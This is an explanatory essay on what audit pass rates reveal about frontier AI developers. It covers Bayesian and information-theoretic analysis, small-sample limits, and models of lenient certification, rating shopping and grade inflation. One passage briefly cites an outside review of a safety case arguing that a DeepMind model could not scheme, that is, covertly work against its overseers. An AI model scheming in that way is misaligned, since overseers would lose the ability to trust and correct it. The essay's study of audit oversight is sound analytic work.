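# What third-party audit ratings tell you when nearly every audited AI developer passes

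## What an audit rating is and what a pass is meant to tell

In an audit, a qualified outsider checks an organisation's records, activities and claims against a standard and reports a conclusion. An audit rating gives that conclusion on a fixed scale, which may have only two grades, pass and fail, or several. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists finance, cybersecurity, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation among the industries where such reviews are common.

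The companies that build the most capable AI systems are now joining them. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that an Illinois law requires the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a White House document, signed by six technology companies in September 2026, that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose reports are still to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So nobody yet has a large set of audit ratings of AI developers to study. Most of the evidence on what happens when nearly everyone passes comes from older regimes, chiefly bank supervision and the audits of large online platforms under EU law, and it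 only partly applies to AI developers.

### The auditee, the auditor and the outsider

Every audit involves at least three parties: the organisation being audited (the auditee), the auditor, and an outsider who relies on the result, such as a regulator, customer or insurer. Accountants call them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. Either the auditee or the users may hire the auditor, according to *three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

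Outsiders need an audit because insiders know more than they do. In an AI company, the insiders are the people who carry out the safety policy, and practically everyone else is an outsider. Homewood and colleagues include senior management, the board and most employees among those who know less.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why AI companies shouldn't simply publish everything. Many of the details are legitimately confidential because they would help a thief or a competitor, and many need an expert to interpret them. What companies choose to publish is rarely enough to judge them by, since it seldom includes the exact conditions of a test and readers cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

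The auditor gets around this by examining the confidential material and giving outsiders a conclusion. But outsiders need the audit because they can't see the evidence, so they can't check the conclusion against it.

How much of an audit report readers see depends on who they are. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, while the public will get redacted summaries. ICAEW also warns that when an auditee puts a report on its website, readers who had no part in arranging the audit may not understand what it was for. For example, they could easily mistake a clean report on a developer's data security for a verdict on whether its models are safe.

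### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

An audit of an AI developer usually covers its safety framework, the developer's published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025.

In a compliance review, an auditor checks whether the developer does what its framework says. In an adequacy review, the auditor checks whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it.

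Take one commitment. A developer promises that the safety case for a model will remain accurate after the model's release. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.) Homewood and colleagues use this promise as a mock example and break it into five controls, a control being any policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk:

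- two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the threat model every quarter;
- staff hold a check-in meeting on the safety case after each release.

The compliance reviewer marks each of the five items yes or no. She asks who the two monitors are and whether there are minutes of the meetings. If she marks all five yes, the developer complies.

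The adequacy reviewer asks whether a developer with all five controls in place would notice that its safety case had gone out of date. It might not. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a quarterly review of threats seems slow. A developer could hold every review on schedule, pass its compliance review honestly, and still rely for two months on a safety case that no longer describes its model.

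Vague commitments widen the gap. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. That promise seems almost impossible to break. A framework made up of such lines is easy to comply with, so the review becomes a formality.

Outside assessments of the frameworks themselves suggest that a developer could pass a compliance review with a weak framework. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored published frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for a principle the framework does not mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* reports that most companies scored between 8% and 35% in an assessment of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one framework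 scored 0% on outside validation of its risk models because it said only in general terms that outside parties would be involved "where appropriate", a commitment that a compliance reviewer could easily find the developer had met.

These scores come close to an adequacy review, but they are not audits, because the graders worked from published text. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind complained that SaferAI's report left out some of its safety work. A reader of public documents cannot tell whether that complaint is fair, but an auditor with internal access could.

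### From evidence to a rating

Whichever question the auditor asks, she reaches her rating in steps and discards some information at each one. An international standard, ISAE 3000, sets the general rules for audits of anything other than past accounts. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes its own version, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014).

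No auditor looks at all the evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four tiers: structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (such as process documents and internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as system logs and tests of the model). An auditor who sees only the first tier can work out who is responsible for what, but may miss places where practice differs from the documents. Even an auditor with wide access typically tests a random sample of controls. The audit therefore misses whatever the auditor did not sample, request or receive, including anything that nervous employees kept to themselves.

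**Findings.** The auditor then compares the evidence with the standard and records each shortfall as a finding. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists the parts of a finding. Suppose the framework requires a threat-model review every quarter (the criterion) and the developer held only three in the year (the condition). Nobody took over the task when a manager left (the cause), so the developer worked from an outdated list of threats for some months (the effect). A recommendation usually follows. Under the XRB text, the auditor also keeps a running tally of uncorrected misstatements, meaning errors in what the auditee claims about itself. She may leave out those that are "clearly trivial", and errors that the auditee corrects in time are not counted.

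Next, the auditor decides whether the remaining misstatements are material, individually or together. Roughly, a misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people relying on the report. If the misstatements aren't material, the conclusion is clean. An auditee with no findings and one with nine small findings can therefore get the same conclusion. The standard requires auditors to keep findings separate from the conclusion and to word them so that readers don't think they detract from it.

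If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, she must qualify her conclusion, withdraw, or issue a disclaimer of opinion. A disclaimer states that she has reached no conclusion, so it is neither a pass nor a fail.

The strength of a clean conclusion also varies. In a "reasonable assurance" audit, the auditor states positively that the claims hold up. In a "limited assurance" audit, she does less work and reports only whether she noticed anything that suggests they don't. Under the standard, limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, but readers can't tell which one the auditor gave if the result is shortened to "passed".

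The last loss of information comes at publication, after the auditor has finished. Homewood and colleagues observe that technology companies commonly advertise a security certificate but keep the report behind it confidential. They note that the international body that reviews nuclear plants also keeps its results confidential, though a plant may disclose that a review took place. Brundage and colleagues want the public to see at least a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

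Suppose an auditor checks five yes/no controls and passes any developer with at least four in place. There are 32 possible combinations of results, and six of them lead to a pass. An outsider who learns only that a developer passed cannot tell whether a control is missing, or which one.

### Pass rate, saturation and grade inflation

The pass rate is the share of all audited organisations that get a passing rating, so organisations that get a disclaimer count in the total. If 20 audits produce 15 passes, one fail and four disclaimers, the pass rate is 75%. Leaving out the disclaimers gives 15 out of 16, or 94%, which makes it look as if nearly everyone passed.

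Saturation is the state in which nearly all auditees hold the same rating, whatever the cause. Grade inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in the quality being rated. Either can occur without the other, because saturation describes the spread of ratings at one moment and inflation is a change over time. Top marks for everyone therefore don't prove that the marking was generous, though people often assume they do. Here are four invented cases, each with 20 auditees and two rounds of audits.

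| Case | Auditees that meet the standard, round 1 → round 2 | Auditees that pass, round 1 → round 2 | Saturated in round 2? | Inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditees repair their faults | 12 → 19 | 12 → 19 | Yes | No |
| Auditees were good all along | 19 → 19 | 19 → 19 | Yes | No |
| Auditors become lenient | 12 → 12 | 12 → 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Auditors become slightly lenient | 8 → 8 | 8 → 12 | No | Yes |

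An outsider sees only the pass column, which is identical in the first case, where the auditees improved, and the third, where their marks rose but their quality did not. To tell the two cases apart, she needs a measure of quality that does not come from the rating.

If every AI developer passes its first audit under the Illinois law, that will be saturation, but it cannot be grade inflation, because there will be no earlier ratings to compare with. The auditors may still have been too lenient from the start, and comparing one year's ratings with the next will not reveal that.

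### Ranking, certifying and prompting repairs

How much saturation matters depends on what the outsider wanted the rating for.

A hospital choosing between two AI developers may want to know which is more careful. Brundage and colleagues expect audit credentials to set developers apart in this sort of purchase. They fear that without such credentials, careful developers will pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims and spend less. But if the rating is saturated, with 19 of 20 developers passing, the hospital can rule out the one that failed but can't use the rating to rank the rest.

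Or she may only want to know that an auditee meets some minimum, as a safety mark on a kettle shows without ranking kettles. For certification, a universal pass may be good news, provided that the cut-off (the standard that divides a pass from a fail) is sensible and the auditor would have detected an auditee below it. The second condition matters more, and whether it holds is partly a matter of probability, which the next section covers.

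The remaining use is to prompt repairs, and most of that benefit comes before the audit begins. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they anticipated an audit, and they suggest that developers run an internal review beforehand and fix any problems they find. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release, which the developers then addressed. Those tests didn't produce ratings, so they show that outside scrutiny can lead to repairs, but not that a pass/fail audit will.

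When an audit is meant to prompt repairs, a high pass rate may mean that developers fixed the problems or only that they made more superficial changes. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff change their practices around the expected review date and later return to their old ways. A rating that was correct on the day of the review would then be wrong a month later.

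These uses conflict somewhat. The more faults auditees repair before the audit, the more alike their ratings become, and the less a customer can learn by comparing them. A regulator might reasonably accept that, since she would rather have twenty sound developers than a reliable list of the unsound ones. But she should not infer that developers have repaired their faults just because nearly all of them pass, since an auditor who passes everyone without looking will produce the same result. That auditor's ratings don't rank developers or certify anything, and they give developers who know how the auditor works no reason to repair faults.

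## How to calculate what a pass tells you

To interpret a pass, an outsider needs to know how common serious deficiencies are among audited developers, and how much more likely the auditor is to pass a sound developer than a deficient one. Doctors face the same problem when they read a blood test, so most of the methods here come from medicine.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Suppose 20 out of 100 organisations have a serious deficiency. In audit A, the auditor examines all 100, fails five of the deficient ones and passes the other 95.

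Before an insurer sees any ratings, she should put the chance that a given organisation is deficient at the base rate of 20%. Once an organisation shows her its pass, she should instead use the share of passes that belong to deficient organisations. The auditor caught five of the 20 deficient organisations and missed 15, so that share is 15 out of 95, or 15.8%.

This is Bayes' rule. In words, the chance that an auditee is deficient, given that it passed, is the share of all auditees that are deficient and pass, divided by the share that pass. As a formula, with the vertical bar read as "given":

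P(deficient | pass) = P(pass | deficient) × P(deficient) ÷ P(pass)

For audit A, that is 0.75 × 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.158. If deficiencies caused all of the insurer's losses and she set premiums in proportion to expected loss, a pass would justify a discount of about 21%. That discount is useful, but a pass is far from enough evidence to treat the organisation as safe.

The same rule can be written in odds, which separates the auditor's performance from the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the rate at which deficient auditees pass, divided by the rate at which sound ones do:

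likelihood ratio = P(pass | deficient) ÷ P(pass | sound)

In audit A, the likelihood ratio is 75% ÷ 100%, or 0.75. The odds of deficiency start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by the ratio gives 0.1875, or 15 to 80, which is the same 15.8% probability as before. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring the pass is.

If sound organisations always pass, the likelihood ratio is the share of deficient organisations that the auditor misses. So a pass cuts the odds of deficiency tenfold only if the auditor catches nine out of ten deficient organisations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tests of AI models. It defines an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, and calculates it for a clean result on a benchmark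 (a standard set of test tasks). The number of trials testers can run limits how far such a result can move the odds.

### Three audits with the same pass rate

Now keep the pass rate at 95% and change what lies behind it.

In audit B, 20 organisations are again deficient, but the auditor picks her five failures at random. On average, one of the five will be deficient. That leaves 19 deficient organisations among the 95 that pass, or 20%, so a pass doesn't change the insurer's estimate.

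In audit C, only five organisations are deficient and the auditor catches them all. No organisation that passes is deficient.

| Audit | Deficient, out of 100 | Deficient among the 5 failures | Deficient among the 95 passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of deficiency after a pass | Information in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 0.12 bits |
| B | 20 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 20% | 0 bits |
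| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.29 bits |

An outsider who sees only the ratings cannot tell these audits apart. All three produce 95 passes and five failures.

Few auditors assign ratings at random, as Audit B does, but even a careful auditor's ratings can be useless or misleading if the outsider wants to know something that the auditor did not examine. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have weak safety frameworks, vague enough that all 20 pass a compliance review. Of the 80 developers with demanding frameworks, five miss a commitment and fail. The pass rate is again 95%, and 20 of the 95 developers that passed have weak frameworks. A pass therefore slightly raises the chance that a developer has a weak framework, from 20% to 21%, even though the auditor made no mistakes.

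Rogan and Gladen argued in 1978 that a process is a "test" only if it detects disease better than chance, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. By that standard, audit B is not a test, and a compliance review of vague frameworks does not test whether those frameworks are adequate.

### Measuring the information in bits

The score in the last column of the table is the amount of uncertainty that an audit's ratings, including failures, remove on average. Calculating it takes two steps.

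The first step is to measure the uncertainty itself. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) describes entropy as how surprising a random event is on average. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂(p) bits. A fair coin that lands heads is worth 1 bit, an event with a one-in-four chance is worth 2 bits, and a certainty is worth nothing. Entropy averages this over every possible outcome, weighting each by its probability:

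H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

With a base rate of 20%, the insurer's uncertainty about one organisation before the audit, measured as entropy, is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.72 bits.

The second step is to see how much uncertainty is left once she knows the rating. The average reduction is the mutual information between rating and deficiency:

I = H(deficiency) − H(deficiency | rating)

In audit A, a failure leaves no uncertainty, because every organisation that failed is deficient. A pass leaves a 15.8% chance of deficiency, which has an entropy of 0.63 bits. Passes make up 95% of the results, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.63, or 0.60 bits, and the audit has removed 0.12 bits. Audit B removes no uncertainty. In audit C, the insurer starts with only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, because deficiencies are rare, and the audit removes all of it.

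Mutual information is symmetric. As Benish (2020) explains in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, knowing the test result is as informative about the disease, on average, as knowing the disease is about the result. The information in a set of ratings therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the ratings themselves, which is 0.29 bits if 95% pass and 5% fail. The pass rate sets only this maximum. Audit C reaches it, audit A provides less than half of it, and audit B provides no information.

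The cap falls from 1 bit when half of all auditees pass to 0.47 bits when 90% pass, 0.08 bits when 99% pass, and zero when everyone passes.

A good audit can still get a low score. If 100 sound organisations go to a competent auditor and all pass, the ratings carry 0 bits, the same as if there had been no audit. Bits measure how well ratings separate one auditee from another, so they matter more for ranking developers than for certifying them. Bits also don't measure the stakes. In Benish's example, the death of a patient who had a 50-50 chance of survival contains as much information as a coin landing heads.

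### Why a rare failure can be worth so much

The 0.12 bits in audit A is an average over 95 passes and five failures, and about 94% of the information comes from the failures. Benish scores a single result by its relative entropy, the average drop in surprise when the new probabilities replace the old ones. A failure in audit A raises the chance of deficiency from 20% to 100%, which gives 2.3 bits. A pass lowers it from 20% to 15.8%, which gives less than 0.01 bits.

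Real tests can behave like this too. Benish discusses the exercise electrocardiogram, in which doctors look for a dip in one part of the heart's trace while the patient exercises. On average, the test is not much help in deciding whether a patient has significant coronary heart disease. But a dip of 2.5 mm or more occurs in 19.5% of patients with the disease and only 0.5% of those without it, so finding one multiplies the odds of disease by 39.

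A regulator who dismisses an audit regime because nearly everyone passes may therefore be ignoring useful information. If sound developers almost never fail, she should take each failure very seriously, while giving passes little weight. But rarity alone doesn't make a failure informative. In audit B, failures are as uninformative as passes.

### What merging grades does

Suppose now that the auditor uses four grades, and that 10% of auditees get the top grade, 60% the second, 25% the third and 5% the lowest. The entropy of these ratings is 1.49 bits, which is the most information they could carry. Merging the top three grades into "pass" means that 95% of auditees pass, and it lowers that maximum by about four-fifths, to 0.29 bits, even though the auditor did the same work.

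Researchers use the same entropy formula to compare health questionnaires on which many people tick "no problems", as in *A head-to-head comparison of the EQ-5D-5L and 15D descriptive systems*. The formula measures only how evenly raters use the scale. An auditor who assigned the four grades at random in these proportions would also score 1.49 bits, even though her grades would contain no information about the developers.

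Applying these four grades to audit A shows how much information merging them loses. We will assume the 20 deficient organisations are spread as follows.

| Grade | Organisations | Of which deficient | Chance of deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Third | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Lowest | 5 | 5 | 100% |

With all four grades, the ratings provide 0.30 bits of information about whether an organisation is deficient. Merging the passing grades into a single "pass" reduces this to the 0.12 bits seen earlier. An insurer who sees only "pass" would charge every passing organisation as if its chance of deficiency were 15.8%. That is about three times the actual chance for an organisation in the second grade and about a third of the actual chance for one in the third.

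Real data from the exercise electrocardiogram show the same loss. Doctors can sort the dip into six bands by size or simply call any dip of 1 mm or more "positive". According to Benish, the single cut-off loses about a third of the information over most of the range of base rates. The loss is greatest for patients with the clearest results. A dip of 2.5 mm or more multiplies the odds of disease by 39 if the doctor reports the band, but by only about 4.4 if she just reports "positive".

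Merging can never add information, because anyone who has the full grades can do the merging herself.

### When there are only a few developers

The examples so far assume 100 auditees and known rates. There will be far fewer audited AI developers, and an outsider will have to estimate the rates from a few audit results.

Suppose that six developers undergo an audit and all six pass. The observed failure rate is zero, but the underlying rate, at which this auditor would fail such developers in the long run, could be well above that. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the equivalent problem in early drug trials, where a handful of patients take a new treatment and none has a bad reaction. If the true failure rate is π, the chance that n independent auditees all pass is (1 − π)ⁿ. To find the highest rate compatible with the results at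 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for π:

highest compatible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After six passes out of six, the 95% upper limit on the share of such developers that an auditor would fail in the long run is 39%. An auditor who fails 39% of them would still pass six in a row one time in 20. With twenty independent passes, the limit drops to 14%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 independent passes, but Homewood and colleagues found only twelve companies with a published framework to audit.

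The limit applies to how often developers fail the audit, and the share that are deficient may be much higher. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Suppose the auditor catches one deficient developer in four, as in audit A, and never fails a sound one. Even if all six developers were deficient, the chance that all would pass is 0.75⁶, or 18%. Six clean results from this auditor therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that every developer is deficient. Twenty clean results would rule out only a deficiency rate above 56%.

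Repeated audits of the same developers don't give the independent results that the formula assumes. If the same six developers pass every year for five years, the formula gives a limit of 9.5% for the 30 passes, but that limit isn't justified. A developer that passed last year probably has much the same staff, framework and habits this year. If the auditor is the same too, she may overlook whatever she overlooked last year.

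Statisticians handle this with a design effect, a number by which they divide the sample size. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of results per developer, and ρ measures how alike one developer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different developers) to 1 (identical). In *A longitudinal cohort study of soil-transmitted helminth infections*, for example, researchers tested 880 children four times each, for a total of 3,520 measurements. They put ρ at 0.2, so the design effect was 1.6 and the measurements were worth only 2,200 independent ones.

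For the six developers with five audits each, a ρ of 0.2 would make the 30 passes count as about 17 independent passes, with a limit of about 16%. With a ρ of 0.8, they would count as about seven, with a limit of about 34%. With a ρ of 1, they would count as six, one for each developer. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same effect among patients of the same medical practice, where the effective sample size "approaches the number of clusters".

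Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI developers. It should be lower than for a savings bank, for example, because AI developers change their models and staff quickly. Thirty identical results don't help to estimate ρ, because some results must differ to show whether they vary between developers or between years.

Adding another kind of audit helps, but usually less than it seems to. Benish analyses a study of 1,057 patients with suspected blood clots in which doctors used both a clinical checklist and a blood test. The checklist provided 0.111 bits of information and the blood test 0.125. Together they provided 0.197 bits, less than the sum of 0.236, because some of the information overlapped. A developer's safety audit and its security certificate would presumably overlap too if both auditors relied on the same internal documents.

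### Finding the missing numbers

Edwards and colleagues set out how the observed rate depends on the quantities behind it. In the language of audits:

failure rate = detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

The detection rate is the share of deficient auditees that fail, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound auditees that fail. An outsider who has only the pass rate doesn't know either of these, or the base rate, which is the share of all auditees that are deficient. Even if she assumes that sound auditees never fail, a 95% pass rate fits a base rate of 5% with all deficient auditees caught, 10% with half caught, or 50% with a tenth caught. The chance that an auditee that passes is deficient is then 0%, 5% or 47%.

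To narrow this down, somebody has to check a sample of the audits against a better standard, as a validation study does for a medical test. For audits, this would mean back-checks, in which a second party repeats the inspection. The sample must be fairly large. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers their estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study, which included only 32 people without HIV.

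Some reviewers doubt that such numbers are worth publishing for AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of the argument that a Google DeepMind model could not scheme, meaning covertly work against its overseers. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence numerically, with measures such as likelihood ratios, and found this valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles. But they left the figures out of the main text because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The reviewers used five verbal categories instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

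That seems a sensible way to report a single review. An insurer who sets a price or a regulator who decides how far to rely on a pass is still assuming some likelihood ratio, whether or not she writes it down. To choose one on evidence, she would need the following besides the pass rate:

- what counted as a deficiency in the audit, and whether it is the kind she cares about;
- the base rate of such deficiencies, estimated from something other than the ratings;
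- the detection rate;
- the false-alarm rate;
- the number of auditees in each grade before anyone merged the grades, with disclaimers of opinion counted separately;
- the number of different developers and different auditors behind the results, and how many of the results are repeats.

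## How to find out why nearly everyone passes

An outsider who wants to know why nearly everyone passes needs evidence beyond the pass rate. Six explanations cover most cases. Several can be true at once, but each tends to show up differently in the data.

### Six explanations and the traces they leave

Nearly everyone may pass because the auditees are good. A minimum standard ought to be one that competent organisations meet. The companies that build the most capable AI models are few, rich and closely watched, so it wouldn't be surprising if nearly all of them kept the promises in their own safety frameworks. If so, the pass rate should be high from the first round, a second auditor should agree with the first, and serious failures should be rare afterwards.

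Nearly everyone may also pass because auditees fixed their faults when they knew an audit was coming, which is what a regulator hopes for. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles, where restaurants began to post hygiene grades in the late 1990s. Jin and Leslie reported that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, doubts that the grades caused the whole drop, because a television exposé had just prompted the county to hire twenty more inspectors and close restaurants at three times the previous rate.

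Hospital accreditation, a formal approval that follows an inspection, provides another example. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compares deaths in the same South Korean hospitals before and after accreditation. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell significantly, while staffing and the kinds of patients did not change significantly. The study had no unaccredited hospitals for comparison, so deaths may have fallen because treatment was improving everywhere.

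If developers are actually fixing problems, auditors who work as hard as before will record fewer findings in each round, and some measure of quality outside the audit will improve. If staff only make temporary changes for the audit, the improvement will fade after it ends.

A third possibility is that only strong organisations volunteered. Asseyer and Weksler, two economists who study certification, recall a classic "unraveling" argument that this shouldn't last. Suppose ten developers have qualities from 1 to 10, and customers assume that any developer without an audit is average, at 5.5. Those above 5.5 get audited. The average of the rest is now 3, so the developers at 4 and 5 get audited too, and so on until only the worst one is unaudited. But the argument requires audits to be cheap and customers to notice which developers lack one. Otherwise weak developers can go unaudited for years,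 and the pass rate will drop when audits become compulsory. The Illinois law will rule out this explanation for the largest developers, but the White House pledge won't, because it is voluntary.

The fourth explanation is that the standard is low, perhaps because the auditee wrote it. A vague safety framework has this effect, and a regulator can also lower the standard. According to Ho, a restaurant in Louisville, Kentucky, needed 93 points for an A until 2010, 90 from January 2011 and 85 from September 2011. After a change like that, more auditees pass even though their underlying scores are the same. Another sign of a low standard is an audit report with many serious findings and a clean conclusion.

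Fifth, the auditor may be lenient, or the developer may have shopped around for a lenient one. If so, pass rates will differ between auditors with similar clients, and developers will tend to change auditors after a bad result and do better with the new one.

Finally, a failing grade may hurt the auditee so much that auditors avoid giving it. In a non-random survey that Ho mentions, only 1% of respondents said they would eat at a New York restaurant graded C. An auditor who fails an AI developer might block a product launch or end up in court. She may prefer to raise the problem privately and wait for the developer to fix it, which is harmless if the developer does. When auditors avoid failing grades, scores cluster just above the cutoff, and the cluster grows as the stakes rise.

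### A certifier who profits by revealing little

Economists have modelled how auditors and their clients can produce a high pass rate without bribery or incompetence. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) describes a certifier who examines goods for a fee and chooses how much to tell buyers.

In a simplified version, each seller has a good worth between $0 and $100, with values spread evenly, and only the seller knows its value. If the certifier publishes exact values, sellers of poor goods gain nothing by paying for certification. The certifier then earns the most by charging $25, which only sellers with goods worth more than $50 will pay, so she averages $12.50 across all sellers.

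Now suppose she gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers offer $50, the average value, for certified goods and assume that uncertified goods are worthless. Every seller will therefore pay up to $50 for a certificate, so the certifier earns four times as much by revealing nothing.

If some goods would harm the buyer, the certifier should reject those and certify the rest. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimum, which involves neither lying nor leniency. *Coarse Grades* notes that real certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which sell pass/fail labels, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

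The result assumes that there is one certifier, that she announces a disclosure rule and sticks to it, that buyers assume the worst about any seller without a certificate, and that sellers cannot change their quality. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose their quality, which is closer to an AI developer deciding how much to spend on safety. In their model, a certifier raises quality, but by less than if buyers could observe quality themselves.

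### Shopping for a rating

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower or a bundle of loans will default. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that if a seller can obtain several ratings and publish only the best, published ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest and, on average, right.

Suppose a developer deserves 70 points and needs 75 to pass, and each auditor's score is equally likely to be ten points too high or too low. With one auditor, the developer has a 50% chance of passing. If it can hire two and publish the better result, the chance is 75%, and with four it is 94%. If auditors erred by only one point, the developer would score 69 or 71 and fail however many it hired.

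Shopping for a favorable rating works only when honest auditors disagree. Sellers had paid for their own credit ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings became inflated only later, when assets grew complex enough for agencies to reach different answers and shopping became worthwhile. Auditors of AI developers have few settled methods, so they may well disagree at least as much.

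The model also assumes that the client sees a rating before deciding whether to publish it. Outsiders are fooled only if they don't know, or forget, that there may be worse, unpublished ratings.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models agencies that knowingly understate risk to win business. An agency weighs the fee from a flattering rating against the damage to its reputation if someone finds out. Suppose the fee is $2 million and exposure would cost the agency $15 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected cost is $1.5 million, so the agency profits on average from the flattering rating. If the chance is one in five, the expected cost rises to $3 million, which is more than the fee.

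In this model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take those ratings at face value and when a good reputation is worth less to the agencies. This holds only if clients can refuse to buy an unfavourable rating and some investors take ratings at face value. A regulator or insurer who always reads the full report would weaken the incentive to inflate.

Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but Skreta and Veldkamp find that more agencies make the bias worse, and Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve investors less well than one. The findings differ because Lizzeri's certifier commits to a disclosure rule before she examines the goods, while in the shopping models the client can hide a rating it doesn't like. So we can't assume that more audit firms will make ratings of AI developers more honest unless somebody prevents developers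 from hiding the bad ones.

### Passing weak candidates along with strong ones

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) studies how schools grade when employers cannot tell whether high grades reflect a good class or generous marking. The same reasoning applies to an audit firm that wants its clients to do well.

Suppose an auditor has ten clients, of which eight are strong in a good year and four in an ordinary year. Good and ordinary years are equally common, and outsiders never learn which kind they are in. An honest auditor would pass only the strong clients. But if outsiders expect honesty, a dishonest one can pass eight clients in an ordinary year too, and outsiders will believe all eight are strong.

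Outsiders eventually work this out. Since an average of six out of eight passing clients are strong, they assume each passing client has a 75% chance of being strong. The weak clients that passed are still better off than if they had failed, but strong clients now get less credit than they deserve. Over both kinds of year, the clients as a group gain nothing, and outsiders lose information. The auditor would do no worse by being honest every year, and a pass from her would be better evidence that a client is strong. But she can't prove that she is honest, and in each ordinary year she is tempted to pass four extra clients.

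Chan and colleagues also find that grade inflation spreads, because when one school inflates its grades, another can more easily pass off its mediocre students as good. Likewise, if outsiders believe that the whole industry has good and bad years, many passes from one audit firm make many passes from its rival more believable.

The model assumes that outsiders cannot measure quality and that the grader cannot commit to a standard. A VoxEU column on grade inflation objects that schools free to grade strategically may also invest more in teaching, which can leave employers better off even though grades are less informative. The equivalent in auditing would be a firm that works harder to improve its clients. Either way, the model predicts that the pass rate will stay high in years when quality falls.

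### Look for scores bunched at the cut-off

The easiest test needs only a list of scores. It compares the number of auditees that narrowly passed with the number that narrowly failed. The two numbers should be similar unless the cut-off itself affects the results.

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Inspectors start from 100 points and subtract some for each violation, and a restaurant with 90 or more gets an A. Ho collected the results of 37,040 inspections between 2007 and 2011. Of 11,813 establishments, 703 had a latest score of exactly 90 and only two had 89. Of the 8,941 that received a letter grade, eight got a B and none got a C.

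Restaurants or inspectors could be responsible for this. Restaurants have little reason to be cleaner than an A requires, but they can hardly control their scores to the point. Inspectors have that control because they can, for example, deduct either two points or four for a dirty food surface. One San Diego inspector told a reporter in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that he would "usually warn somebody at that point". Restaurants can also pay for a new inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that scored below 90 had an A again within a day, but Ho found too few such cases to explain the gap.

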